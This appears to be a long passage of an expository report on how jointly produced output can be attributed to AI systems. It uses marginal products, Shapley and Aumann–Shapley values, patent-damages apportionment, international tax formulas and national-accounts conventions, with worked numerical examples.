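
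### Inputs that need each other in fixed proportions

Under the Cobb-Douglas function, a firm can make up for having fewer lawyers by using more AI, at least to some extent, but some work doesn't allow this. Suppose every case needs exactly one unit of AI review and one unit of a lawyer's time to sign it off, and the firm has 100 units of each. Output is limited by the smaller quantity, so the firm can complete 100 cases.

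Adding one unit of AI review produces no extra cases, because no lawyer is free to sign off the result, while removing one unit loses a case. The marginal product of AI review is therefore 0 or 1, depending on whether a unit is added or removed, and the same is true of labor. If the firm had one spare unit of AI review, the method would credit labor with all 100 cases. If it had one spare lawyer instead, the method would credit AI with all 100. The firm has constant returns to scale, since doubling both inputs doubles output, but Euler's theorem doesn't apply when the two quantities are equal because the derivatives it requires don't exist there.

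Wieser illustrated this with a hunter who faces a charging tiger with a rifle and one last cartridge. Together, the rifle and cartridge are worth the hunter's life, which Wieser set at 100. If x is the value of the rifle and y that of the cartridge, we know only that x + y = 100, and one equation can't determine two unknowns.

Wieser thought that markets usually get around the problem because the same inputs also appear in other combinations:

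x + y = 100

2x + 3z = 290

4y + 5z = 590

With a third input z and two more products, the equations have one solution, in which x is 40, y is 60 and z is 70. Wieser believed that a modern economy contains more than enough combinations of inputs to solve for the value of almost every input.

This produces definite numbers, but they are closer to prices than to contributions. Suppose the value of the third product falls from 590 to 480 and nothing else changes. The solution is now x = 55, y = 45 and z = 60. The first input's share of the first product has risen from 40 to 55, although that product is still worth 100 and the firm makes it in the same way. If the first input were an AI service in a law firm, its attributed output could rise by more than a third because of a price change in an unrelated industry.

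### Team production

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Alchian and Demsetz tried to explain why firms exist. They imagined two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck together. An observer who knows only the total weight loaded in a day cannot tell how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz called this team production, in which output is not a sum of separable parts, each from one input.

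Their test is whether the marginal product of one input depends on how much of the other is present. In the running example it does, since one more unit of labor raises the marginal product of AI services from 0.3000 to 0.3021. This tiny change is enough to make the output inseparable. For two bricklayers working on separate walls, the change would be zero, so their output would be separable.

The example doesn't contradict them. It is team production with clear shares of 30 and 70, but those shares came from a formula that no manager has. A manager who sees 100 units of AI services, 100 units of labor and 100 units of output can't tell whether the exponents are 0.3 and 0.7 or 0.6 and 0.4, because both fit perfectly. To find out, the manager would have to change the inputs and see how output responds, while keeping everything else the same.

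Alchian and Demsetz proposed monitoring people's inputs instead of measuring each person's output. A specialist checks whether the men are really lifting and has the power to replace them. The specialist keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else, and so has a good reason to check carefully. On this account, an ordinary firm with an owner and employees is partly a way to manage work whose output nobody can divide. A company can similarly monitor an AI service through its usage logs, although those only measure volume.

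### Small changes and large ones

Amartya Sen objected to using marginal products to divide output, even where economists can measure them. In a 1982 review, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014), he granted that they are useful for deciding how to use additional resources. But he denied that they show which resource produced how much, and said that the opposite view "confounds the marginal impact with total contribution". In the running example, 0.3 describes only the 101st unit of AI services. Multiplying it by 100 treats every unit as if it added the same amount, including the first few, without which output would have collapsed.

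Sen also complained that this way of thinking ignores prices. An Indian barber may cut hair as well as a British one but earns much less. Similarly, an AI service that reviews the same contract for a firm in Mumbai and a firm in London may add more to the London firm's revenue simply because clients there pay higher fees.

In an exchange printed in the New York Review of Books in June 1982, the economist Peter Bauer, whose book Sen had reviewed, replied that Sen had not said how he himself would treat joint production. Sen answered that joint production becomes a central moral problem only for people who, like Bauer, base their morality on what each person produces. This is a fair answer, and it also makes the problem easier for regulators, because an official who wants to prevent harm doesn't have to decide who deserves the output.

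Defenders of marginal products can reply that most economic decisions are about small changes. If one more unit of AI services costs 0.25 units of output and adds 0.3, the firm should buy it, and it doesn't need to know what the first 100 units contributed. A government considering a slightly higher tax on AI services would also want to know about small changes. Sen's objection makes no practical difference to decisions like these, as Sen largely conceded.

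The reply fails when a trigger concerns a whole system. Suppose a regulator wants a firm to have backup plans once the loss of an AI system would cut its output by half. By marginal product, the system in the running example accounts for 30% of output, so the rule doesn't apply, even though the firm would lose all its output if the system went down.

A marginal share can also stay the same as dependence grows. If the firm uses ten times as much AI with the same labor, output roughly doubles, from 100 to 200. The marginal product of AI services drops from 0.3 to 0.06, but their share remains at 30%, because in a Cobb-Douglas function the share always equals the exponent. A trigger set at 40% would never take effect, however much AI the firm used. As AI use grew, the share would rise under a function in which AI replaces labor more easily and fall under one in which it replaces labor less easily.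 The choice of function would therefore largely determine whether the trigger could ever take effect.

Marginal shares make more sense in a rule for taxing or sharing gains, because a tax office needs figures that don't add up to more than the firm produced. But under the competition that Clark and Wicksteed assumed, a firm keeps buying AI services until the last unit adds only what it costs, so the AI share of output equals what the firm pays for AI. The tax office could get that figure from the supplier's invoices, but it would just be measuring the supplier's revenue, which California and New York already use as a threshold.

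Some rules don't require dividing an outcome into shares. Wieser compared the economist's problem with a murder trial. A murder has countless causes, including the weapon, the opportunity and the killer's upbringing, but the judge decides who is legally responsible and holds that person to account for the whole deed, without working out a percentage for each cause. SB 53's "materially contribute" test for catastrophic risk comes close to this, although a tax office couldn't use such a test.

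## Does the Shapley value settle how to divide it?

A tax office that bills an AI supplier for its part of a joint result needs shares that add up to that result, whether or not output grows in proportion to the inputs. The best-known rule with this property is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. It gives each contributor the average amount it adds across every order in which the contributors could join.

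In the earlier example, the AI service and the reorganization together raised the law firm's output from 100 cases to 200. Either could have come first.

| Order of arrival | AI service adds | Reorganization adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI service first | 20 | 80 |
| Reorganization first | 90 | 10 |
| **Average** | **55** | **45** |

Each row adds up to the gain of 100, so the averages do too. Removal value is instead the amount each contributor would add if it arrived last.

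Game theorists call the contributors players. If there are n players, and v(S) is what a group S of them can produce without the others, then player i gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of players in S and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two players, that fraction is always one half.

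### Why this average and no other

Shapley proved that only this rule meets a short list of requirements. Hart, in *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, states them as four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to everything the players produce together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
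- Additivity: dividing two results separately and adding up each player's shares gives the same answer as dividing the combined result.

Shapley himself counted three, because he merged the null-player axiom with efficiency.

The law firm example shows how the proof works. Of the 100 extra cases, 20 need only the AI service, 10 need only the reorganization, and 70 need both. The null-player and efficiency axioms give the 20 to the AI service and the 10 to the reorganization. Symmetry splits the 70 equally, since neither contributor can produce any of them alone. Additivity then gives the AI service 20 + 35 = 55 cases and the reorganization 10 + 35 = 45. Any game can be split into parts like these, each of which needs a particular set of contributors. The axioms fix the division of each part, even when it is negative, so they allow only one overall division.

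The equal split of the 70 is easy to dispute. The staff might have spent a year on the reorganization and an afternoon installing the software, but the shares would be the same unless someone first subtracted the cost of that work from the output. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) describes a variant that gives up symmetry and accounts for which contributors have to come before others. If the firm could only have designed its new process after it had the AI service, the second row of the table drops out and the AI service gets 20 instead of 55.

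Additivity is a strong assumption too, but the Shapley value can be derived without it. Hart cites a 1985 theorem by Peyton Young that replaces additivity and the null-player axiom with a single requirement, that a player's share depend only on what that player adds to each group. The result is again the Shapley value. Different ideas of fairness lead to the same formula, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

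### Essential partners and interchangeable rivals

The firm that used 100 units each of AI services and labor, with exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, would produce nothing if either input were missing. If all the AI services are one player and all the labor is another, whichever is added second raises output from 0 to 100, so each gets 50. Dividing by marginal product gave them 30 and 70. The exponents don't affect the Shapley shares here, because the calculation uses only the output with and without each whole input. Exponents of 0.01 and 0.99 would also give 50 each.

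Now suppose a worker can produce 1 unit of output with either of two interchangeable AI systems, A and B, and using both adds nothing. The three players can arrive in six orders.

| Order | Worker adds | System A adds | System B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, A, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Worker, B, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, worker, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, worker, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, worker | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, worker | 1 | 0 | 0 |
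| **Average** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

Each system has a removal value of zero, because the other can take over. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, worked out the same game with gloves, where a pair is worth $1 and a glove without a match is worth nothing. The owner of the only left glove gets about 67 cents when there are two right gloves and 89 cents when there are eight. With eight, each owner of a right glove gets just over a cent. Under perfect competition, the price of right gloves would be zero in both cases. Shapley thought it reasonable to give their owners some credit for their bargaining power, since they could agree to withhold gloves and drive up the price.

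But bargaining power isn't the same as contribution. Suppose system A does all the work and B is a backup that the firm has never switched on. The Shapley value still gives each of them a sixth. Leaving B off the list of systems raises A's share to a half, while listing eight systems that could have done the job, including A, lowers it to 1/72. The usage logs show only that A did everything, so they can't settle which list is right.

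### Who counts as a player

How the people are listed matters as much as how the AI systems are listed. Suppose an AI system and a law firm's staff are both essential, so each gets half. If the partners and associates are listed separately, and the firm needs both groups to finish a case, there are three essential players instead of two. The AI system's share falls from 50% to 33%, although nothing in the firm has changed. If the staff were listed under ten essential job titles, it would fall to 9%.

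A supplier can do the reverse by listing its model and its search tool as two essential players, which raises its share from a half to two thirds. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, analyze this trick in markets for training data, where a seller might split a dataset across several accounts. They prove that no payment rule can both match the Shapley value for every reported list of players and guarantee that nobody gains by splitting.

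*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) examines votes in which a group wins once it reaches a quota, and finds that a voter who splits into two can gain or lose power. But a supplier would presumably work out whether splitting would help before deciding how to register its products.

Burnat and Davidson propose grouping accounts that submit the same or nearly the same data and treating each group as one player. In simulations, cheaters who submitted copies earned 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times under the grouped version. Catching a seller who cuts a dataset into pieces that don't overlap takes other evidence, such as links between accounts, because there are no copies to find. Regulators already do something similar when they count a developer's affiliates together, as California does for revenue. Grouping can stop a company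 from passing itself off as several players, but it doesn't settle whether forty lawyers count as one player or forty, which changes the AI system's share even though nobody is cheating.

### Inputs that come in small units

Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the rule to games with vast numbers of tiny players, which gives a better answer for inputs that a firm can buy in small amounts. *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* explains how the idea applies to sharing costs: every unit of every good is treated as a separate player.

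Imagine the 100 units of AI services and 100 units of labor cut into tiny pieces that arrive in random order. By the time a fraction t of the AI services has arrived, about the same fraction of the labor has too. A piece of AI services therefore adds its marginal product at that mix, and its share is the average over all values of t:

AI share = A × ∫₀¹ ∂Q/∂A(tA, tL) dt

In the running example, the marginal product of AI services at fraction t is

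0.3 × (tL / tA)^0.7 = 0.3 × (L / A)^0.7 = 0.3

The t cancels and the marginal product is 0.3 at every t, so AI services get 100 × 0.3 = 30 and labor gets 70, which are exactly the marginal-product shares. The same holds whenever returns to scale are constant, because scaling all inputs equally leaves their marginal products unchanged. *Marginal cost price rule for homogeneous cost functions* (Haimanko, 2002) proves a corresponding result for prices. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV* (Aumann and Shapley, 1970) shows that, under suitable conditions including constant returns, this division is the only one that no group of players could improve on by breaking away.

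The Aumann–Shapley version also corrects the marginal-product method where returns aren't constant, so that the shares add up to total output. With exponents of 0.5 and 0.7 and an output of 100, the shares become 41.7 and 58.3 instead of 50 and 70.

It removes the problem with job titles in this case. Splitting labor into partners' hours and associates' hours, with exponents that add up to 0.7, still leaves AI services with 30. More generally, according to *Aumann-Shapley Pricing*, nobody gains under this rule by splitting or merging their demands.

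But it only works if every input comes in small units, and a trained model is a single piece. Shapley considered a similar game in which one landlord owns a field and many peasants work it. The landlord's share is the harvest averaged over every number of peasants that might already be there when the landlord arrives. The table below applies the same reasoning to the running example. In every row, the firm uses the same inputs and produces the same 100 units.

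| AI services listed as | Labor listed as | AI share | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| one player | one player | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| one player | many tiny players | 58.8 | 41.2 |
| many tiny players | one player | 23.1 | 76.9 |
| many tiny players | many tiny players | 30.0 | 70.0 |

In the second row, an AI system that arrives when a fraction t of the labor is present adds 100 × t^0.7, which averages 100 / 1.7 = 58.8.

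A supplier that sells queries by the thousand looks like many tiny players, but the model that answers them looks like a single player, as does a workforce that bargains through a union. A trigger set at 40% would take effect only in the top two rows. Shapley found that breaking up players makes little difference if they are all small to begin with, so the choice of how to count players matters more in frontier AI than it would in an industry with hundreds of minor suppliers.

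### What it means for a player to be absent

Someone also has to decide what happens when a player is missing in order to fill in v(S). In the law firm's table, a firm without the AI service had no AI at all. Suppose instead that it would have used a rival's service and handled 118 cases under the old document review and, as before, 190 after the reorganization. The AI service now adds 2 cases if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 6 instead of 55. The reorganization gets 76. The two shares add up to 82, the gain over a firm with the rival's service and the old review.

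The effect of losing the system also depends on who else loses it. If one law firm has to give up its AI service, clients may move to competitors that kept theirs. If every firm gives it up, clients have no such competitor to move to. Shapley's theory requires v(S) to be a single number that group S can count on regardless of what everyone else does. Shapley warned that such a number is not always an adequate description of a game.

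Machine-learning researchers face the same question when they use Shapley values to explain predictions. They treat each feature of the input, such as a person's height or weight, as a player and divide the prediction among the features. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that someone must define what a missing feature is before a model can be treated as a game. One common choice is to set the feature to zero. They show that this choice can produce different attributions for the same man from two identical models. Being male contributes nothing to his prediction if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1.

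Averages over many people avoid that absurdity but also require choices. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) compare two popular ways of filling in missing features, one of which accounts for how the features are related, and note that the two agree only when the features are independent. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that in methods based on the Shapley value, the most consequential assumption is often the definition of v.

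The four axioms therefore determine the shares only after someone has chosen the players and the baseline, which is what replaces an absent player. They include no rule for making either choice.

### Combinations that never happened

Even with both choices made, the calculation needs an output figure for every combination of players. Each player can be in or out, so n players have 2ⁿ combinations. The law firm had four combinations and observed two of them. Chen and colleagues illustrate the formula with a company whose profit depends on which employees choose to work that day. With 20 employees, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and trying a new one each working day would take about 4,000 years.

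A computer can shorten the calculation by sampling orders at random. Chen and colleagues compare 24 algorithms, many of which use such shortcuts. But each sampled combination still needs an output figure, and most of the combinations that matter for an economy have never existed. No country has had modern AI systems without electricity, or data centers without workers. An economist would have to model such economies and would then be dividing up the model's output.

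Some companies use the Shapley value this way. *Valuing an Engagement Surface using a Large Scale Dynamic Causal Model* (Mukerji, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Amazon for estimating what a shopping feature is worth. The feature recommends products, answers questions and helps with repeat orders, and it reaches customers through three channels. The researchers fitted a model to three years of weekly data on about 100 million customers and simulated what would have happened without the feature. If the loss from removing all three channels is set at 100, the losses from removing each one alone are 21.1, 53.9 and 29.3, which add up to 104.3. Because removal values like these don't add up to the total, they can't go straight into the accounts. When several businesses create value together, the team therefore uses Shapley values by default, so that its valuations match the revenue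 in the financial statements.

Matching the accounts doesn't make the individual shares right. When a customer used the feature and bought something in the same week, the model treated the feature as the cause of the purchase and not the other way round. Without these same-week effects, the estimated value was about a quarter lower. Mukerji and colleagues acknowledge that such a model's output can't be checked against any observable truth. Amazon also had far better data than a government would have about the whole economy.

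Training data is an easier case, because researchers can try the combinations. They leave out some of the data, train the model again and measure how well it performs. *AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) goes further and divides the credit for an AI-generated image among the training images, the base model, the fine-tuning and the prompt. It scores each combination by how closely the images that combination produces resemble the final one. When the base model is missing, it substitutes a default model in some combinations and assigns a value of zero to others.

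The scores gave some credit even to images that had almost nothing to do with the final one. Shi and colleagues therefore added a penalty for contributors that have little value on their own and a discount for earlier stages of production, and tuned both to human judgments. They report that the resulting shares are closer to what people consider fair, which may be enough for a marketplace that wants to keep its sellers happy. But the adjusted shares are no longer Shapley values, so they are not guaranteed to satisfy the four axioms. Their agreement with the opinions used to tune them is also weak evidence that those opinions were right.

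Defenders of the Shapley value can fairly reply that every attribution method needs a list of contributors and a counterfactual, and that most methods leave them unstated. Calculating the Shapley value requires someone to write them down, so a company that objects to its share can point to the number it thinks is wrong. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. The rule also prevents two suppliers from both claiming the same 70 cases, and it gives equal shares to suppliers that contribute equally.

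These advantages matter when people have agreed on the list and mainly want a consistent way to divide the total. *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982) reports that Cornell University adopted Aumann–Shapley prices for its internal telephone billing, where calls come in small units and the university can work out what they cost. A tax on an AI system's contribution would give the parties a reason to fight over the list. In the game with one worker, a supplier could cut its taxable share from a half to a sixth by persuading the tax office to count one rival that the firm had never used.

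## How do courts and tax authorities divide jointly made value?

Courts and tax authorities often have to divide value that several things produced together, even though no theory gives a single correct division. They adopt a convention, such as a royalty or a formula, and let those who must pay dispute how it applies to them. Patent courts use such conventions to value single features of a product, and tax authorities use them to divide a company's profit among the countries where it was earned.

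### Valuing one feature

When a company uses a patented invention in a product without permission, an American court may have to decide how much of the product's value comes from the invention. Lawyers call this apportionment.

The rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Garretson v. Clark* (1884). The patent covered a better way of clamping a mop-head, and the rest of the mop was old. The patent owner proved what the mop-heads cost and sold for, and claimed the whole difference. The Court allowed only nominal damages, a token sum. It held that a patent owner must either separate the value of the patented feature from the rest, with "reliable and tangible" evidence, or show that the whole machine owes its value to that feature.

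On the same day, in *Black v. Thorne*, the Court also allowed only nominal damages for patented furnaces that burned wet fuel. The furnaces worked, but other methods in common use gave the same results at the same cost, so the furnaces' removal value was zero. Also, nobody had shown that users generally paid a license fee.

Courts now usually require experts to start their calculations from the smallest saleable unit, the smallest thing a company sells that contains the invention. Otherwise, jurors who hear that a product earned billions may award too much even at a low percentage. In *Cornell University v. Hewlett-Packard* (2009), a jury awarded $184 million, or 0.8% of $23 billion in sales of processor modules. The judge kept the 0.8% but applied it to the processors alone, reducing the award to $53 million. Even a processor has many features, so the expert may have to divide its value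 further.

Suppose a company has sold 100,000 subscriptions to a software package for law firms, and one feature, which finds duplicate documents, infringes a patent. An expert might work through the following steps.

| Step | Per subscription | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the whole package | $1,000 | $100 million |
| Price of the document-review module, which the company also sells separately | $300 | $30 million |
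| Extra amount customers pay for a version with the feature | $20 | $2 million |
| Profit on that extra amount, after the cost of providing the feature | $15 | $1.5 million |
| Advantage over the best unpatented alternative, which would have earned $9 | $6 | $600,000 |

The expert then imagines the two companies negotiating a license just before the infringement began. The seller would pay at most $6, because at any higher price it would earn more by using the alternative. If the patent owner has licensed the feature to similar companies for $4, a reasonable royalty is probably between $4 and $6, or $400,000 to $600,000 in total.

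This is a price two companies might have agreed on, not a measure of the feature's contribution. If someone invented a better unpatented alternative that would have earned $13, the seller would pay at most $2 for the patented feature, even though that feature would work exactly as before.

### What courts accept as evidence

For years, many experts used a shortcut that gave the patent owner 25% of the expected profit. In *Uniloc v. Microsoft* (2011), Uniloc claimed that the activation feature in Microsoft's Office and Windows infringed its patent on a way to register software. Uniloc's expert found an internal Microsoft document that valued a product key at between $10 and $10,000. The expert took a quarter of the $10 figure and multiplied it by nearly 226 million licenses to get $565 million. The jury awarded $388 million.

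The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for American patent cases, agreed that Microsoft should get a new trial on damages. As the finance professor Roy Epstein recounts, the judges called the 25% method "fundamentally flawed" and warned that courts would no longer admit evidence based on it. They objected that the method would start from the same split for a pioneering hard drive as for a tiny improvement in photographic film. Adjusting the 25% afterward didn't fix this, because the starting point had nothing to do with the case. The expert had also checked the result against Microsoft's $19 billion of revenue from the two products, although customers didn't buy them for the activation feature.

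In *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC*, decided by the Federal Circuit in 2025, EcoFactor's expert had testified that Google should pay a certain amount for each Nest thermostat because three other companies had agreed to that rate in earlier licenses. But those licenses specified lump sums and described the rate only as what EcoFactor believed was reasonable. Two also stated that the payment was not based on sales. EcoFactor's chief executive insisted that the lump sums were calculated from the rate, but admitted that nobody at the company had seen the sales figures needed to do so.

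The judges ordered a new trial on damages by eight votes to two. They accepted that any reasonable royalty involves some approximation, and that two reliable methods can produce different amounts from the same facts. But whether three companies had agreed to a rate was a matter of fact, and the contracts didn't support the expert's claim that they had. The court did not review whether the expert had properly separated the value of the patented feature from that of the rest of the thermostat.

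The procedure is slow and expensive. EcoFactor sued in January 2020, and more than five years later the two companies still faced a second trial over damages. In *Federal Circuit tightens standard for patent damages experts*, the law firm White & Case expects virtually any error of this kind to lead to a new trial.

### Dividing one profit between countries

A multinational group usually consists of many separate companies that buy from each other, and the prices they charge one another determine where the profit appears. Suppose an AI developer trains its models in country A and sells access to them through a subsidiary in country B. If the subsidiary's yearly fee for using the models rises from $60 million to $90 million, $30 million of profit moves from B to A, even though the group's activities haven't changed.

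Most countries therefore require arm's-length prices, the prices independent companies would have agreed on. Tax authorities can check these easily when such companies trade the same thing, such as crude oil or standard cloud storage. But companies rarely sell their most valuable technology to outsiders, so a comparable price may not exist.

One alternative is the profit-split method. Suppose the AI developer (A) and its subsidiary (B) together make $100 million in profit. The tax authorities first give each company a normal return for its routine work, say $20 million for A's data centers and $10 million for B's sales office. They divide the remaining $70 million by what each company contributed, often measured by its spending on technology and brand. If A did 80% of that spending, it gets another $56 million, for a total of $76 million, and B's total is $24 million. Spending is easy to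 verify but is only a proxy for contribution, since a failed research project counts as much as a successful one that cost the same.

American states mostly avoid these calculations when they tax a company that operates in several of them. They treat the business as a whole and divide its profit with a formula. The traditional formula gives equal weight to sales, payroll and property, but many states now use sales alone. The two formulas give very different results for the same AI developer.

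| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales | 30% | 70% |
| Share of payroll | 80% | 20% |
| Share of property | 70% | 30% |
| **Profit with all three weighted equally** | **$60 million** | **$40 million** |
| **Profit by sales alone** | **$30 million** | **$70 million** |

If both countries use the same formula, their shares add up to the whole profit. If A uses the three-part formula and B uses sales alone, together they tax $130 million on a profit of $100 million. If they swap formulas, they tax only $70 million. In *Moorman Manufacturing v. Bair* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a rough approximation good enough and accepted the risk of such an overlap. It allowed Iowa to use sales alone although other states used different formulas.

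A company that hires more people in a state with a payroll factor pays more tax there, so a state that wants jobs has a reason to count only sales. The property factor normally covers only land, buildings and equipment, so it leaves out a trained model even if the whole business depends on it.

### A fixed share of high profits

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has led negotiations on a formula for the whole world. Its proposal, called Amount A, would let countries tax part of the profit of very large companies that have customers there, even if the companies have no office or staff in the country. According to the OECD's *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* (2023), it would apply to groups with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit above 10% of revenue, with exceptions for some industries,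 such as mining and regulated finance. The amount to divide would be

Amount A = 25% × (profit − 10% of revenue)

Suppose an AI company has €50 billion in revenue and €15 billion in profit. The first €5 billion of profit is taxed under existing rules. A quarter of the other €10 billion, or €2.5 billion, becomes taxable in the countries where its customers are, in proportion to sales. A country with 8% of the sales could tax €200 million, minus an adjustment if it already taxes some of the company's high profits. A company with the same revenue and a profit of €5 billion or less would owe nothing under Amount A.

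Governments can agree to a flat percentage in a treaty without working out what the models, the engineers or the customers contributed. The Federal Circuit rejected a flat percentage because the expert had to prove what one particular invention was worth.

The treaty also has fallback rules for missing information. In an OECD example, a company knows which stores made 60% of its sales and has delivery addresses for another 30%. For the last 10% it knows only the region, so it divides those sales among the region's countries in proportion to their consumer spending. Companies could ask for a binding ruling on how Amount A applies to them. Related transfer pricing disputes still unresolved after two years would generally go to a panel of the two tax authorities, two independent experts and an independent chair.

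Amount A is not in force. The OECD expected it to give customers' countries the right to tax about $200 billion in profit a year (*Inclusive Framework releases new multilateral convention to address tax challenges*, 2023). The treaty takes effect only if at least 30 countries ratify it, including the home countries of at least 60% of the affected groups, so in practice the United States must ratify it. The Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement* cites estimates from the U.S. Congress that American groups would generate about 70% of the reallocated profit and that the U.S. government would lose $1.4 billion in revenue in one year. Bloomberg Government's *Future Global Tax Talks Must Clearly Define the Problem to Solve* raises another objection, that negotiators set out to tax digital businesses and ended up with a rule for nearly all very large, profitable companies.

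Motala writes in *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit of seven large economies, that the part of the deal containing Amount A has "effectively been shelved". Talks on taxing digital business continue, and the seven governments expected a progress report by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). Many developing countries prefer a separate United Nations tax treaty. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) reports that negotiators were meeting in Nairobi in early December and aim to finish the text in 2027, but that the United States has said it will reject the outcome.

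### Why rough answers work for money

When these systems work, it is because they deal with money and mostly with past events. The court or tax office knows who would have to pay. Sales, wages and license fees are already in the company's accounts, and the largest groups must also report their income, taxes and activity for each country. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026) examines how 142 jurisdictions apply that requirement. Both sides can dispute the amount afterward, and a tax office that charged too much can refund the excess with interest.

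Companies can still get around the rules by transferring the rights to a new technology to a subsidiary in a tax haven before its value is known, then paying that subsidiary large royalties at prices that look reasonable. Bajpai cites an estimate from the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, that governments lose $311 billion a year to multinationals shifting profits into tax havens. A sales formula makes moving the technology less useful, but a company may still be able to sell through an independent distributor in a low-tax country. Amount A is meant to prevent this by counting sales where the final customer is.

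A safety trigger would lack most of what makes these methods workable. The regulator would usually know which developer to hold responsible, except for untracked copies of open-weight models, but an unreleased model has no recorded sales to examine. A hearing held after harm occurs is too late to prevent it. Rough figures are also riskier, because a regulator who underestimates an AI system's contribution by a fifth may leave a dangerous system unsupervised. Unlike a tax error, the resulting harm could not be corrected with a refund.

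A rule for taxing or sharing AI profits would have a known payer, audited accounts, time for appeals and a way to correct mistakes. Like the Windfall Clause, it could also avoid attribution. For example, the tax office could take a fixed share of the profit that the law firm's AI supplier makes above a 10% margin, without deciding whether to credit the system with 180 cases, 90 or 10.

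## What do national accounts record when an AI system is used?

The sales, wages and purchases that tax offices check also go into national accounts, a country's official statistics on production, income and spending. Their best-known figure is gross domestic product (GDP), the total value added in the country. A company's value added excludes what it bought from other companies, so statisticians can add up the figures without double counting. When a business uses an AI system, statisticians can find what it paid for the system and its total sales, but not how much of those sales the system caused.

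### Following one payment

Suppose a law firm pays $1 million a year for an AI service. The developer pays $0.6 million of that to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends $0.1 million on electricity and repairs.

| $ million | Receives | Pays other companies | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cloud company | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Electricity and repair companies | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
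| **Total** | | | **1.0** |

The whole $1 million becomes value added among the suppliers, though less than half of it belongs to the developer. The law firm subtracts the same $1 million from its sales. The change in its value added then depends on how many more cases it finishes and what it can charge for them. In the next table, all the suppliers are in the same country and all the clients are households.

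| | Before the AI service | More cases, same price | More cases, lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Price per case | $10,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Law firm's revenue | $10.0 million | $12.5 million | $10.0 million |
| Goods and services it buys | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Law firm's value added | $8.0 million | $9.5 million | $7.0 million |
| Suppliers' value added | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
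| **Contribution to GDP** | **$10.0 million** | **$12.5 million** | **$10.0 million** |

If the price stays the same, GDP rises by $2.5 million. Statisticians record $1 million of the increase at the AI suppliers and $1.5 million in legal services, where it isn't identified as the work of an AI system. If competition pushes the price down to $8,000, clients get 250 more cases for the same money. GDP in current dollars doesn't change, because the law firm's value added falls by as much as the AI suppliers' rises.

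The dollar totals in the last column would be the same if the firm had finished its usual 1,000 cases at the old price and replaced $1 million of wages with the AI service. To tell the two situations apart, statisticians need a price index for legal services. If the index shows a 20% fall, they divide $10 million by 0.8 and correctly find that output has risen by a quarter. But suppose the firm bills $500 an hour, and each case now takes 16 hours instead of 20. An index based on hourly rates would show no change in price, so the statistics would miss the extra 250 cases. In a Federal Reserve staff note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn that price declines can distort measured output in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue.

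Economists at the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts, work through a similar case in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025). They imagine a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the finished program for $100. The AI provider's value added is $25 and the software company's is $75. They point out that valuing the AI's part in the program at $25 ignores any gain in productivity. That gain should end up in the software company's operating surplus, roughly its profit before depreciation, where it is "not separately identifiable".

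### A purchased input or an investment

GDP would be higher if the law firm spent the same $1 million on software to keep for five years instead of on a subscription. Statisticians treat long-lasting software as investment, like a building, so they do not subtract its cost when calculating the firm's value added. In the lower-price example, the firm's value added would be $8 million instead of $7 million, and GDP would be $11 million instead of $10 million, even though the firm would handle no more cases.

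Software that a company builds for itself also counts as investment. In another BEA example, a telecommunications company's own staff develop an AI customer-service program. Statisticians value the research at $50 and the finished software at $50, and add $100 to GDP, although nobody has sold anything.

The developer's payment to the cloud company can also count as either a purchased input or an investment. Computing is a purchased input when it is used to answer the law firm's questions, but training the next model is research and development, which statisticians have treated as investment since an earlier revision of the international rules. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, note that treating training as investment depends on the company recording it as research in its own books.

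The current international rules, the 2025 System of National Accounts, list AI as a distinct type of software and treat data as an asset. The IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* explains that statisticians will value purchased AI and data at market prices, and those a company produces for itself at the cost of production. Cost is easier to find than value, but it can be a poor guide to it. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) points out that the same training data becomes more valuable as models improve, so the data's value depends on the value of what it helps to produce.

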